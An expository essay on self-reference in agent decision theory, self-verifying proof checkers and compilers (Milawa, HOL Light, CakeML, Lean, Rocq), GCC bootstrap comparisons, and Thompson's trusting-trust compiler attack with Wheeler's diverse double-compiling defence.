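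Adding uncertainty often fails too. An agent can never be certain that its hardware works, so it might give every action a small probability. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that it may then imagine the wrong situation when it considers an unlikely action. An agent that always turns left might expect to turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so conclude that turning right would be a disaster. If that is why it always turns left, it never tests the conclusion.

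The agent could instead occasionally take each action at random and learn from the results. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this as the probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule for agents whose beliefs come from a logical inductor. Without it, these agents can fail in the same way. The agent must be unable to predict the random choices, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing about its normal decisions. It also loses money whenever it randomly takes the worse action, so removing the random choices looks like an easy way to save money.

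Even then, the agent can learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine it applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare random theft may go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't predict it, so the agent may conclude that stealing is safe. But the interviewer would see a policy of stealing in the code and wouldn't hire the agent.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes that the agent reason about altered copies of itself. To evaluate the $10 bill, it considers a copy whose code takes that bill outright at this decision. The copy's choice involves no contradiction, so the agent compares the bills correctly. But the method fails when other programs read the agent's text. Suppose the agent plays against its own copy, which, like CliqueBot, cooperates only with programs whose text exactly matches its own. A version altered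 to cooperate outright has different text, so the agent predicts that its opponent would defect. That prediction is wrong for the unaltered agent, whose text does match.

Another option is to hide the agent's source code from its proof search. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* objects that this restores the barrier between agent and world that the model was meant to avoid. The agent would also have trouble recognizing copies of itself.

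Soares and Fallenstein argue that a full solution needs an account of logically impossible alternatives, such as what would happen if a program returned something other than its actual output. People take the $10 bill without difficulty even when they know in advance that they will. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody yet has a formal account of how people do this, not to predict that intelligent machines will get stuck in this way.

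## Proof checkers and compilers verified with their own help

The agents in the previous sections exist only in models, but people who build working proof checkers face part of the same problem. They want a faster checker and want to know that it accepts nothing false. One way to find out is to have the old checker check a proof of this.

### A checker that installs its replacement

Jared Davis built Milawa for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. His dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009), starts with a program called Level 1, which accepts only proofs made of the most primitive steps. Level 1 is simple enough for people to review its code in the ordinary way. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015), Davis and Myreen report that the checking function takes up about 800 of the 1,700 lines of Lisp in the kernel (the part of a proof checker that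 has to be right). But Level 1 proofs are enormous.

A command called `switch` replaces the checker with another program. The kernel carries it out only if the current checker has already accepted a proof of the "fidelity claim". For a new checker N, the claim is roughly:

for every x, if N accepts x, then there is a p that Level 1 accepts and that has the same conclusion as x

This must hold for every list of axioms and earlier theorems that N might be given. The comparison is always with Level 1, even when Level 6 checks the claim about Level 7.

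One example is the rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A". Level 1 lacks this rule, so it needs the extra line "not A or A" and then a cut, which combines the two lines into "B or A". Davis wrote a function that turns any Level 1 proof of "A or B" into a Level 1 proof of "B or A", then proved that the output is well formed, has the right conclusion and passes Level 1. Given those proofs, Level 2 only checks that one formula is the other with its sides swapped, and never runs the function.

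Artemov's explicit reflection requires a function that constructs the Level 1 proof, and Milawa has one for every proof method it installs. But the fidelity claim requires only that the Level 1 proof exist. Moore writes in *Milawa* that the proof "does not have to be generated". The kernel therefore uses the rule that infers φ from a proof of □φ, which needs outside justification.

Milawa's rewriter, which simplifies formulas by applying known equations, has two versions. The slow version records every major step so that another function can expand the record into a full proof, while the fast version keeps no record. Davis proved that the two always reach the same result, which is the usual argument for an optimization, and Levels 9 and 10 accept the fast version's results directly.

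Davis had hoped to verify all of this with Level 1 proofs, but they were too large to construct, so he worked up through eleven levels. Level 2 adds only 26 simple rules, yet the Level 1 proofs leading to its fidelity claim take up 1.7 gigabytes. Level 11 can apply whole sequences of proof methods in one step. All the proofs together contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes.

To measure the gain, Davis and Myreen built a proof of one moderately difficult theorem at each level. These are some of the results:

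| Checker | Size of the proof (million memory cells) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | construction failed after using 25 GB | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 8 h 44 min |
| Level 4 | 1,117 | 47 min |
| Level 7 | 222 | 31 min |
| Level 9 | 129 | 7 min |
| Level 11 | 27 | 3 min |

The proof is about 300 times smaller at Level 11 than at Level 2, and checking it is about 190 times faster. The gain varies with the theorem, and moving up a level doesn't always help. This proof takes slightly longer to check at Level 5 than at Level 4. Unlike the sentence Solovay constructed to show a huge saving, this theorem was one that somebody needed.

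Davis planned the proofs in another prover, ACL2, and built them with Milawa's own user interface, which lets users skip proofs and add any axiom. Neither program needs to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

The fidelity claim is about N as a mathematical function, but the kernel runs N as a Lisp program. If the two differed, the running checker could be wrong even if the claim were true. Milawa's kernel creates both from a single definition and rejects any later redefinition. Trusting the running checker also requires assuming that the Lisp system runs the program correctly.

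### Checking the first checker from outside

The fidelity claims establish that Level 1 could prove anything that Level 11 proves, but not that Level 1 is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Milawa's logic cannot prove its own soundness if it is consistent.

Davis and Myreen therefore used HOL4, a prover with a stronger logic, to prove that Milawa's logic proves only true statements, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that the Lisp system runs the code correctly. The last proof was the hardest. Ordinary Lisp systems have tens of megabytes of source code, so they wrote a small one, Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. The resulting theorem is that Milawa's kernel running on Jitawa never proves a false statement, however anyone uses `switch`. This theorem justifies the reflection rule from outside Milawa. If everything Milawa proves is true, then a proved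 fidelity claim is true, and the missing Level 1 proofs do exist.

The verification meant giving up speed. Working through all the levels takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a good ordinary Lisp system. The theorem also assumes that HOL4 is right, that the description of the processor matches the real one, and that a small unverified C program, which sets aside memory and handles input and output, works correctly.

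### HOL inside HOL

HOL4 and HOL Light belong to a family of provers for higher-order logic (HOL), in which statements can range over sets and functions. HOL Light's kernel is only about 400 lines of OCaml code. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel.

A proof that a logic is sound also proves that it is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL Light cannot prove the soundness of its own logic unless that logic is inconsistent. Harrison instead did two proofs in which the prover's logic is stronger than the logic being verified. In the first, ordinary HOL Light proves the soundness of HOL without the axiom of infinity, which asserts that some type has infinitely many members. In the second, Harrison proved the soundness of full HOL by adding an axiom to the prover that asserts the existence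 of a much larger type. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) calls it a large cardinal axiom.

A soundness proof of HOL Light carried out in HOL Light is weak evidence that the logic is consistent, because an inconsistent HOL Light could also prove it. The proof is much better evidence against ordinary mistakes, such as a rule that mixes up two variables with the same name. Somebody trying to prove such a rule sound gets stuck at the faulty case, and is unlikely to get past it by accidentally using an inconsistency.

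Harrison's model left out definitions, which can introduce contradictions. Suppose a user defines a constant c as "the type α has two different members", where α can stand for any type. Then c is false if α has one member and true if it has two. Since c is a single constant, the definition makes true equal to false. HOL provers avoid this by requiring that every type variable in a definition also appear in the type of the constant. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, extended the soundness proof to cover definitions. Their proof adds no axiom. It takes as a hypothesis that a universe of sets with certain properties exists, which HOL can state but cannot prove.

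*Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that Harrison also did not verify the OCaml system or the translation of the code into logic. HOL Light relies on OCaml to ensure that only the kernel can create a theorem. But OCaml then allowed programs to change the characters in an existing string, so a user could prove one theorem and then edit it into another. Kumar and colleagues avoided OCaml by generating a kernel in CakeML, a related language, and a proof that the kernel follows HOL's rules.

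A soundness proof like this can also justify a shortcut. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used one to give HOL4 a reflection principle. They distinguish the "outer" HOL, which does the reasoning, from the "inner" HOL that it reasons about:

1. Suppose inner HOL has a proof of φ. By the soundness theorem, φ is true in every model of inner HOL.
2. Assume that outer HOL has a large enough type, and use it to build a model in which the symbols of φ mean the same as they do outside.
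3. Then φ is true in that model, and so φ itself holds.

Outer HOL can therefore infer φ from the fact that inner HOL proves it. Löb's theorem doesn't block this inference, because inner HOL lacks the assumption about the large type. Fallenstein and Kumar designed that assumption to match the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the same assumption that made the countdown of theories T₇, T₆, T₅ consistent. They also extended the method to an infinite series of such types, with successors in mind. So a real prover can run the countdown, though nobody has used it to run an agent that rewrites itself.

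### A compiler that runs inside the logic

CakeML's compiler is a mathematical function defined in HOL4's logic. Its correctness theorem is similar to Leroy's for CompCert, but it allows the machine code to stop early if it runs out of memory. Its developers can add any optimization as long as they prove that this theorem still holds. The compiler inlines functions, folds constants, removes dead code and decides which values to keep in the processor's registers.

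The choice of registers doesn't need a verified algorithm. An outside program can propose an assignment, and a verified function checks that no two values in use at the same time share a register. If any do, the compiler discards the proposal and makes its own assignment. This is the arrangement of suggester, verifier and fallback from Fallenstein and Soares's model. It works here without a reflection principle because the verifier checks each proposal separately.

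A function in a logic is not yet a program that a computer can run. Compiling it with an ordinary compiler would bring back everything that the proof was meant to exclude. *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February 1948–22 August 2017* (2018), a memoir of the computer scientist who started the HOL project, describes the way round this as "bootstrapping". The developers let HOL4 do the compiling. In outline:

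1. HOL4 has a theorem that, for every source program P, the machine code compile(P) behaves as P does.
2. A tool translates the function "compile" into a CakeML program C and proves that C computes that function.
3. HOL4 works out compile(C) by logical inference. The result is a theorem of the form compile(C) = M, where M is a particular long string of bytes.
4. By steps 1 and 2, running M computes the function "compile".

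M is a working compiler, and no earlier compiler had any part in turning C into M. Step 3 is much slower than running a compiler normally, but the developers only need to do it once per version.

When M compiles C with the same settings, it should return M, because it computes compile(C), which is M. Ordinary compilers have no such proof, so their builders compare binaries instead. The optimizations in M don't cause the problems they cause for quines or CliqueBot, because the compiler reads the program it receives and never its own machine code.

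Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues built Candle, a version of HOL Light, on top of CakeML. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle produces follows from HOL's rules, whatever code the user enters, and the proof extends down to the machine code.

They later used this proof to make Candle faster. Even to show that 5! = 120, HOL Light has to derive a small theorem for each step of the calculation. Candle's kernel now contains an interpreter that does the calculation directly and returns the final equation as a theorem. Before adding it, they proved that HOL's ordinary rules can derive every equation it returns. This result corresponds to Milawa's fidelity claim, but it was proved in HOL4 rather than in Candle itself. The interpreter speeds up some calculations by several orders of magnitude. It accepts only functions on natural numbers and pairs, and the user must first prove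 the equations that define those functions.

Even Candle depends on a prover, HOL4, that nobody has verified in this way. HOL4 is an ML program, as *Metamath Zero* notes, and it ran on an ordinary ML system when it checked these proofs.

### Fast evaluation without a proof

Lean users can get much of the same speed from a command called `native_decide`. To prove that a large number is prime, for example, a cautious user would have Lean's kernel evaluate a primality-testing function step by step. With `native_decide`, according to Lean's documentation, Lean instead compiles the function, runs it, and adds an axiom that the answer is "true". This works for any function that Lean can compile, which is far more than Candle's interpreter can handle. But no proof connects the machine code with the function's definition, so the compiler becomes part of the trusted base.

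Before 2026, Lean's kernel called compiled code while checking a proof, which could lead it to accept a contradiction. *soundness bug* (Carneiro 2023) gives the example of a function that draws a random byte and returns "true" if the byte is 128 or more. The kernel assumes that a function always gives the same answer. Carneiro had it run the function twice, once to prove that the result is "false" and once to prove that it is "true". One time in four, both proofs succeed and together yield a contradiction. Lean also reported that the contradiction depended on no axioms.

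Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different design. Lean now runs the code when it constructs the proof and records each answer as a separate axiom. Anyone can print a theorem's axioms and see which calculations were trusted rather than proved. The change does not make the compiler more reliable.

The compiler has been wrong about very simple things. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, reported in October that Lean could prove 1 equal to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Lean's UInt64 numbers have 64 bits and wrap around, so 0 − 1 gives the largest of them, that 20-digit number. The kernel computed this correctly, but the compiled code returned 1 because the compiler simplified 0 − x to x. (The correct rule is that x − 0 is x.) Together, the two results prove any statement. Irving's unit tests for an interval arithmetic library had caught the error, and a Lean developer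 fixed it within hours.

In ordinary software, this constant-folding bug would produce wrong numbers in programs that subtract from zero, but in a prover that accepts the compiler's answers as axioms, it makes every statement provable.

Two months later cmlsharp (2025) found another contradiction, in a function that combines the elements of an array. Lean uses a simple definition of this function in proofs and a faster one when running code, and the two gave different results in some cases. Users can also attach their own fast version to a function, and Lean doesn't check that both versions give the same results. Eric Wieser said in the same discussion that `native_decide` is "well-known to have soundness bugs", but that they are still worth reporting.

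Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025, has two fast evaluators. `vm_compute` translates expressions into instructions for a simple virtual machine, and `native_compute` turns them into OCaml programs and compiles those. Unlike `native_decide` they are part of the kernel's own machinery, so their results don't appear as axioms. Coq's record of its critical bugs, which runs to version 8.20 of 2024, includes these:

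| Evaluator | Versions | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| `vm_compute` | 8.1 to 8.4 | In types with more than 256 cases, different cases collided |
| `native_compute` | 8.5 | Two different names could become the same OCaml name, which made True and False identical |
| all evaluators, on 32-bit machines | 8.10 | Multiplication of long numbers was wrong |
| `native_compute` | 8.5 to 8.16 | A comparison of two function types looked at the wrong parts |
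| `native_compute` | 8.11 to 8.17 | Functions could turn into arbitrary floating-point numbers |

Some of these are slips that any compiler writer might make, while others concern stored results. From version 8.1 to 8.16, a user's proof script could alter the virtual machine's cache of values, so the machine then computed with wrong values. An older bug affected the kernel's standard evaluator, which avoids repeating work by sharing intermediate results. The record gives the cause as "the invariant justifying some optimization was wrong".

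Coq's separate checker, `coqchk`, contains neither fast evaluator, so most of these bugs could not affect it. A user who runs it over a finished proof regains much of the lost assurance. However, `coqchk` has to redo the calculations the slow way, which may be impractical for proofs that needed a fast evaluator.

### Proving a compiler correct with its own output

An obvious remedy for `native_decide` is to verify Lean's compiler. This became more realistic in 2025, when the developers replaced the old C++ compiler with one written in Lean, making it a program that Lean can reason about. According to Lean's review of that year, only the kernel and the runtime are still in C or C++.

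A proof of this kind will involve many long calculations, and `native_decide` would be the convenient way to do them. To see what goes wrong, suppose the compiler still simplifies 0 − x to x, and somebody wants to prove this rewrite correct for 8-bit numbers. They write a test that compares 0 − x with x for all 256 values of x, and run it with `native_decide`.

1. The compiler translates the test. It applies its own rule and replaces 0 − x with x.
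2. The compiled test compares x with x, 256 times.
3. Every comparison succeeds, so Lean adds the axiom that 0 − x equals x for every 8-bit x.

The faulty rule passed because the test relied on it. If the kernel ran the same test, it would compute 0 − 1 as 255, and the test would fail. A correct rule and this faulty one both pass the compiled test, so passing is not evidence for either.

Even if only a small part of the proof uses `native_decide`, a compiler bug that affects that part may give Lean a false axiom, from which it can derive that the compiler is correct. This failure does not involve Löb's theorem, and a stronger logic would not prevent it.

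Something other than the compiler being verified has to do the calculations in the proof. The kernel can do them, but slowly. As in Milawa, the kernel could instead verify a small evaluator first, and that evaluator could then be used for the next stage. An older compiler could also do the calculations, but the new compiler would then be only as trustworthy as the old one. Even a complete proof would cover only the compiler's source code. The binary that people run was produced by an earlier binary, unless someone evaluates the compiler inside the logic, as the CakeML developers did.

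Lean's kernel is safe from this particular problem because it is compiled by a C++ compiler rather than Lean's own, though the C++ compiler also has to be correct.

### Lean4Lean and MetaRocq

Two projects aim to verify the kernels of today's most widely used provers of this type. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a second checker for Lean, written in Lean. It is 20% to 50% slower than the C++ kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. Because the checker is written in Lean, Carneiro can also use Lean to prove things about it. This verification is far from finished, but he has verified some representative functions and found one soundness bug in the process.

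The largest gap in the theory concerns inductive types, Lean's general method for defining data such as numbers, lists and trees. Lean4Lean checks them in practice, but Carneiro has not yet specified exactly which new equations a valid definition may add. The proof also assumes some properties of Lean's logic without proving them. Separately, Carneiro had shown on paper that Lean 3's logic is consistent if set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is consistent, but Lean 4 changed the logic enough that this proof no longer applies directly. According to the conference abstract for *Lean4Lean* (2026), nobody had formalized a soundness proof for Lean as of January 2026.

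Lean4Lean can check its own source code, but this test is limited because Lean's compiler turns Lean4Lean into machine code, and a fault in the compiler could affect the result.

In the MetaRocq project, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for most of Rocq's logic in Rocq and proved that it accepts exactly what the rules allow. The published version leaves out modules and a few other features. It also assumes that every well-typed program in the logic finishes. That assumption implies Rocq's consistency, so Rocq cannot prove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Sozeau and colleagues describe the result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. People no longer have to trust thousands of lines of code written for speed, only the rules that the code is supposed to follow.

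MetaRocq also takes for granted the guard condition, the test that rejects recursive functions that might run forever. Bugs reported in August 2026 confirm that this is a substantial assumption. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes one that entered the kernel with version 8.20. Part of the test determines which of a function's inputs stay the same from one call to the next, but it checked only calls that a function makes to itself. When two functions called each other, it found no calls to check and treated every input as unchanging. Rocq would then accept a function that never finishes, which could be used to prove that some number equals its own successor. The developers fixed this in version 9.2.0, but OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) records another hole in the same test that was still there in that version.

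### What remains in the trusted base

A machine-checked proof shows that a statement follows from certain axioms and definitions, provided the checker worked. If the statement is "this compiler is correct", readers must still check that the definitions of "compiler" and "correct" match the real things. They must also check the axioms, since a proof that uses `native_decide` depends on one for each calculation. Finally, they must trust the kernel, the program that compiled it and the hardware. A soundness proof for the kernel reduces what they must trust about its code, but some other checker must have accepted that proof.

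Kernels are small, but developers keep adding to them, often for speed. Carneiro reports that nobody ever found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's developers added kernel features for performance, including fast arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for nested inductive types (such as a tree that stores its branches in a list), and these introduced some soundness bugs.

In July 2026 such a bug allowed Lean to accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers generated by a simple rule. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI assistance. According to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof appeared on July 25, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour after that report.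 The kernel had failed to check the types of some arguments in nested inductive types. Days earlier, Lean (2026) had released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where such a program could already do worse.

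Rocq's kernel had a bug in 2026 that resembles the stale cache in the first section. Users can switch off one of its consistency checks inside a module, and the check should come back on when the module ends. According to Red Hat's bug tracker, the kernel kept a second copy of this setting and did not restore it. A user who looked up the setting would see that the check was on, while the kernel still accepted definitions that lead to a contradiction.

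Having several checkers helps with errors like these. By June 2026 Lean had at least three besides the original, two written in Rust and one in Lean, and slides from Lean (2026) recommend comparing their results because disagreements expose bugs. nanoda, one of the Rust checkers, did not have the bug behind the Collatz disproof. But it had a different bug at the time, according to Lean's release notes for the fix (2026), and Kumar demonstrated a single proof that exploited both. Independent checkers are unlikely to have the same bug by accident, but someone trying to get a false proof past all of them needs to find only one bug in each.

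## How compilers that build themselves are checked in practice

Compiler developers were comparing independently produced results long before Lean had several checkers. GCC, the GNU project's compiler, is written in C++, so building it requires an existing C++ compiler, usually an older GCC. Using an earlier version of a compiler to compile a newer one is called bootstrapping. CakeML's developers proved their compiler correct, but nobody has done this for GCC, so GCC's developers look for errors by having it compile itself repeatedly.

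### Three builds and a comparison

By default, according to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a native build compiles GCC three times:

1. The compiler already on the machine compiles GCC's source. The result is stage 1.
2. Stage 1 compiles the same source. The result is stage 2.
3. Stage 2 compiles the same source. The result is stage 3.

The command `make compare` then checks that stages 2 and 3 have identical object files, which hold the machine code for each source file.

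If s is GCC's source and C(s) is what a compiler C produces from it, then stage 2 is stage1(s) and stage 3 is stage2(s). Stages 1 and 2 are different binaries because different compilers produced them, and stage 1 may be much slower. But both should behave as s specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same input.

Suppose a new optimization in GCC's source breaks a kind of loop that GCC's own code contains. The old compiler doesn't have this optimization, so the stage 1 compiler it builds runs properly. Stage 1 then applies the optimization to GCC's source, and the resulting stage 2 compiler has broken loops. When stage 2 compiles the same source, it will probably crash or produce a compiler that differs from stage 2. GCC's source thus serves as a very large test program for the compiler, and GCC's installation manual recommends bootstrapping because it tests the compiler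 more completely and can also make it faster.

If the comparison succeeds, stage2(s) = stage2, so the compiler reproduces itself, but it may still be incorrect. The comparison doesn't detect an unsound optimization that never applies to GCC's own code. For example, the Lean compiler's rule that turned 0 − x into x would go undetected in any compiler that never subtracts from zero. The comparison also doesn't detect a misreading of the language standard in s, because both stages share it.

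Self-compilation also makes incremental builds less reliable. After an edit, build tools normally recompile only the edited file and whatever depends on it, and reuse the other object files. This is fine as long as the compiler hasn't changed. In a bootstrap, however, the edited file is part of the compiler that produced those object files. GCC allows partial rebuilds, but its manual warns that they test the compiler less well than starting from scratch. If a buggy earlier version miscompiled files that nobody has edited since, the bad object files stay in the build, like the old approvals in the hypothetical checker's cache. For that case, the manual recommends `make restrap`, which rebuilds everything that the system's own compiler didn't build.

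### What the output may depend on

Stages 1 and 2 run at different times and keep their data at different places in memory. For a comparison of their outputs to be meaningful, a compiler's output must depend only on the source and the options meant to affect the code, a requirement few other programs have to meet.

A date in the output is harmless in most programs but makes two stages differ. Some object file formats have a timestamp near the start, so GCC's basic comparison skips the first 16 bytes of each file. A compiler that translates functions in parallel can't write each one out as soon as it is ready, because the order would then depend on which thread finished first.

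Memory addresses cause subtler trouble. Compilers keep names and expressions in hash tables, which store each item in a place based on a number derived from it. The fastest number to get is the item's address, because the program doesn't have to read the item. Lookups give the right answer whatever the addresses are, but a program that goes through the whole table visits the items in an order that depends on their addresses.

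In 2006 GCC's comparison failed intermittently for about three weeks on one file of its Java compiler. When a developer ran the same compilation by hand, the result matched. According to GCC's bug tracker, adding a certain option to the command removed the difference, and adding it twice brought it back. The extra characters had shifted the program's data in memory. Sayle (2006) fixed the problem by replacing a hash of a symbol's address with a hash of the characters in its name. According to a comment in the new code, different hash values could change the order in which GCC recorded expressions, and so which registers the final code used. The new hash loops over every character, while the old one needed only one addition.

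Fifteen years later, Jelinek's *non-determinism in -fdump-go-spec* (2021) reported the same shortcut elsewhere. One of GCC's output files could list its lines in a different order on every run because the order depended on hashes of memory addresses. Those addresses change each time because operating systems now load programs at random locations to make attacks harder.

Debugging information can also cause unwanted differences. It tells a debugger which line of source each instruction came from, and requesting it shouldn't change the instructions. GCC's `bootstrap-debug` build option, described in its installation manual, tests this by building stage 2 without debugging information and stage 3 with it, then comparing the two after removing the information from stage 3. While analyzing a failure on SH processors, Kazumoto Kojima found a hash table that had 53 slots in one case and 51 in the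 other, because GCC had chosen the size from a count that included debugging entries (Kojima (2015), in *Bootstrap stage 2/3 comparison failure*).

Two optimizations broke the comparison this way within weeks of each other in 2023. One improved the estimates GCC uses to decide which values to keep in registers, but it treated debugging entries as real instructions. The estimates therefore depended on whether the user had asked for debugging information, and GCC could no longer bootstrap on 32-bit Intel machines. *Fixing i686 bootstrap failure because of pushing the equivalence patch* (Makarov, 2023) fixed this by replacing a test with one that ignores those entries.

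The other was a change to the vectorizer, which rewrites loops so that one instruction handles several values. Pinski (2023), in *--with-arch=native bootstrap is broken on `Xeon(R) D-2166NT`*, reported that the comparison failed when GCC was built for certain Intel processors. In one object file, a single instruction compared register A with register B in stage 2 and B with A in stage 3. The next instruction only tested whether the two were equal, so both versions were correct. The developers took twelve days to find the cause. The vectorizer checks that a value has exactly one use in a loop, and the new code counted the same use again for every statement that mentioned the value, including statements that exist only for the debugger. GCC's ordinary test suite had shown only one new failure, which the developers had already fixed.

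By Leroy's standard, the swapped comparison was sound. It became an error because another program checks the machine code for an exact match. GCC's developers chose this test, and a team that never compares stages can let its compiler hash on addresses. But the team would lose an easy way to detect a damaged compiler. If harmless differences are common, nobody can tell which ones come from damage.

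Bootstrap comparisons still sometimes fail. In *erratic comparison failures on very fast machines*, ebotcazou (2008) reported failures that occurred a handful of times a month, always in the same file. In *bootstrap comparison failure*, Scheiner (2025) was helping in August 2025 to track down a failure on Itanium processors in which instructions that store values in memory came out in different orders.

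### When one compiler damages another

*bootstrap.c* (fardragon, 2026) describes an optimization fault that affects the compiler for Zig, a newer programming language. Part of Zig's build produces a version of the compiler as C code, which a C compiler such as GCC then turns into a program called `zig2`. Affected versions of GCC, from 10.0 to 15.1, could overwrite some bytes of `zig2`'s data. When this happened, `zig2` still ran, but every function call in the programs it built pointed to the wrong place, and those programs crashed at once.

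The mistake was in an optimization that splits a compound variable into pieces that can stay in registers. Jambor (2025), in *tree-sra generates wrong code for unions containing structs with holes*, explains that GCC chose the pieces based on types used in the function. If another part of the function used the same memory as a different type, the pieces might not cover all the data in use. The fix makes GCC check for this and leave such variables whole. The bug didn't depend on self-reference, since it also crashed the text editor Emacs, but in `zig2` the damage spread to everything `zig2` compiled. Zig's build now turns off the whole optimization for affected versions of GCC, which Zig's developers call the only reliable workaround.

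GCC has also compiled LLVM incorrectly. LLVM is the set of compiler components behind the C compiler Clang. MaskRay's *GCC 13.3.0 miscompiles LLVM* (2025) describes test failures that appeared when GCC 13.3.0 compiled LLVM at GCC's highest usual optimization level, but not at the level below. Versions 13.2.0 and 13.4.0 did not cause the failures, which came from a faulty change copied only into 13.3.0. MaskRay avoided the problem by rewriting a few lines of LLVM.

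In *Introduce MoveEntryAllocaInit pass*, Popov (2025) suggested finding the fault in a proposed LLVM optimization by building Clang a second time with the newly built Clang, then working out why the second build came out wrong. Popov added that finding the miscompiled part of Clang "tends to be pretty tricky".

Developers noticed all these faults because something crashed or failed a test or comparison. The reports are good evidence that compiling a compiler exposes errors, but we can't use them to determine how many errors stay hidden. They also provide no evidence about a fault that copies itself exactly from one stage to the next.

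### A fault that survives a clean rebuild

In a lecture in October 1983 (*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, 2023), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that such a fault is possible. The lecture appeared in print in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had raised the idea in a 1974 security review of Multics, an earlier operating system.

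Thompson gives a harmless example involving `\v`, which C programmers write for the vertical tab, the character with code 11. A C compiler needs a rule for turning `\v` into 11. If the compiler is itself written in C, its source can define the rule as "when you read `\v`, return `\v`". This circular definition works as long as the binary that compiles it already has the rule. Somebody first has to write 11 in the source and build the compiler. They can then replace the number with `\v`, and each binary will compile the 11 into the next, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

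Suppose the person typed 12 by mistake. Every later compiler built this way would turn `\v` into 12, and nobody could find the error by reading the current source. Stages 2 and 3 would match, since both use 12.

Thompson's main point is that someone could do this on purpose. They alter a compiler binary so that it adds hidden code to some program it compiles, and also recognises the compiler's own source and adds the whole alteration again. Adding the alteration again requires the technique behind quines, because the binary has to reproduce text that isn't in the source it is reading. They can then restore the compiler's source to its clean version, s. An unaltered binary H satisfies H(s) = H, and the altered binary A satisfies A(s) = A. The stage comparison tests for this equation, so it can't distinguish them.

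Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. Thompson added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead of a compiler, and that faults are harder to detect at lower levels.

Using a compiler binary that already works is a common shortcut, and a reasonable one for building a text editor. When it is used to check a compiler, however, the evidence comes from the same binary that is being checked.

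### Two attacks through build tools

*Ken Thompson* (jpluimers, 2016) cites Induc, a 2009 virus in Delphi, as a real compiler virus, though unlike Thompson's example it did not alter the compiler itself. Delphi is a programming system for Windows that comes with a library of ready-compiled code. When an infected program ran on a machine with Delphi installed, it replaced one of those library files with an infected version. Every program built on that machine then contained the virus and could infect other Delphi installations. As Thompson had warned, programmers who read their own source found nothing wrong. Because the compiler was unaltered, rebuilding the library file from clean source would have removed the infection from it, at least until an infected program ran again.

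XcodeGhost, which appeared in 2015, was an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tools for writing iPhone apps. Downloads from Apple were slow in China, so some developers got Xcode from file-sharing services. The altered copies added an extra component to the apps built with them, including WeChat, which had hundreds of millions of users. The alteration didn't copy itself into new versions of Xcode, so developers could remove it by switching to Apple's copy and rebuilding their apps. Downloading from a faster source is safe if the developer checks that the file is identical to Apple's.

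Both cases confirm that clean source can produce a bad program. Neither involved a compiler that reinserted its own alteration when rebuilt, so they are weak evidence about how often that happens. A lack of known cases would also be weak evidence, because the attack is designed to leave no trace in the source.

### Compiling the compiler twice

A different compiler can break the circle. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, works out a test that does this. Let A be the binary under suspicion and s its source, and let T be a compiler from somewhere else that can also compile s. In the simplest case, where A compiled itself, the test goes like this:

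1. Check that A reproduces itself, so that A(s) = A.
2. Compile s with T, and call the result X. So X = T(s).
3. Compile s again, this time with X, and call the result Y. So Y = X(s).
4. Compare Y with A bit for bit.

X will not look like A, because T has its own way of generating machine code. That is why one compilation isn't enough. But if T translated s correctly, X does what s says. If A also does what s says, the two give the same output on the same input:

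Y = X(s) = A(s) = A

If A contains Thompson's alteration and T does not, X doesn't have it either, so Y is a clean compiler and differs from A. The test would also reveal the mistyped `\v`, because T supplies its own value, 11.

Conversely, suppose Y and A match. Then A is exactly what a faithful translation of s produces from s, so A contains nothing that doesn't come from s. Wheeler gives a formal proof of this, which depends on several assumptions:

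- T translates s correctly. It may be slow, and it may have bugs or even hidden alterations, as long as they don't affect this compilation.
- The source doesn't rely on features that T lacks.
- The output depends only on the source and the options. Everything said about addresses, dates and threads applies here too.
- The tester has the complete source and uses the same options and libraries that went into A.
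- The operating system, the hardware and the program that compares the files don't interfere.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers: the small C compiler tcc, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of that Lisp compiler, and GCC, with Intel's C compiler as T. Only the corrupted compiler failed, though tcc at first produced a mismatch for a harmless reason. It stored certain constants in twelve bytes but used only ten, and the other two, which nobody would look at in most programs, held whatever happened to be in memory.

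The test moves trust from A to T, where it is much easier to justify. For T to hide the alteration in A, it would have to change this particular source so that Y matched A in every bit, including the hidden part. The tester can choose T after A already exists, use an old compiler from another kind of machine, or write a slow and simple one. They can also repeat the test with several choices of T, and just one that compiles the source correctly is enough to expose the alteration.

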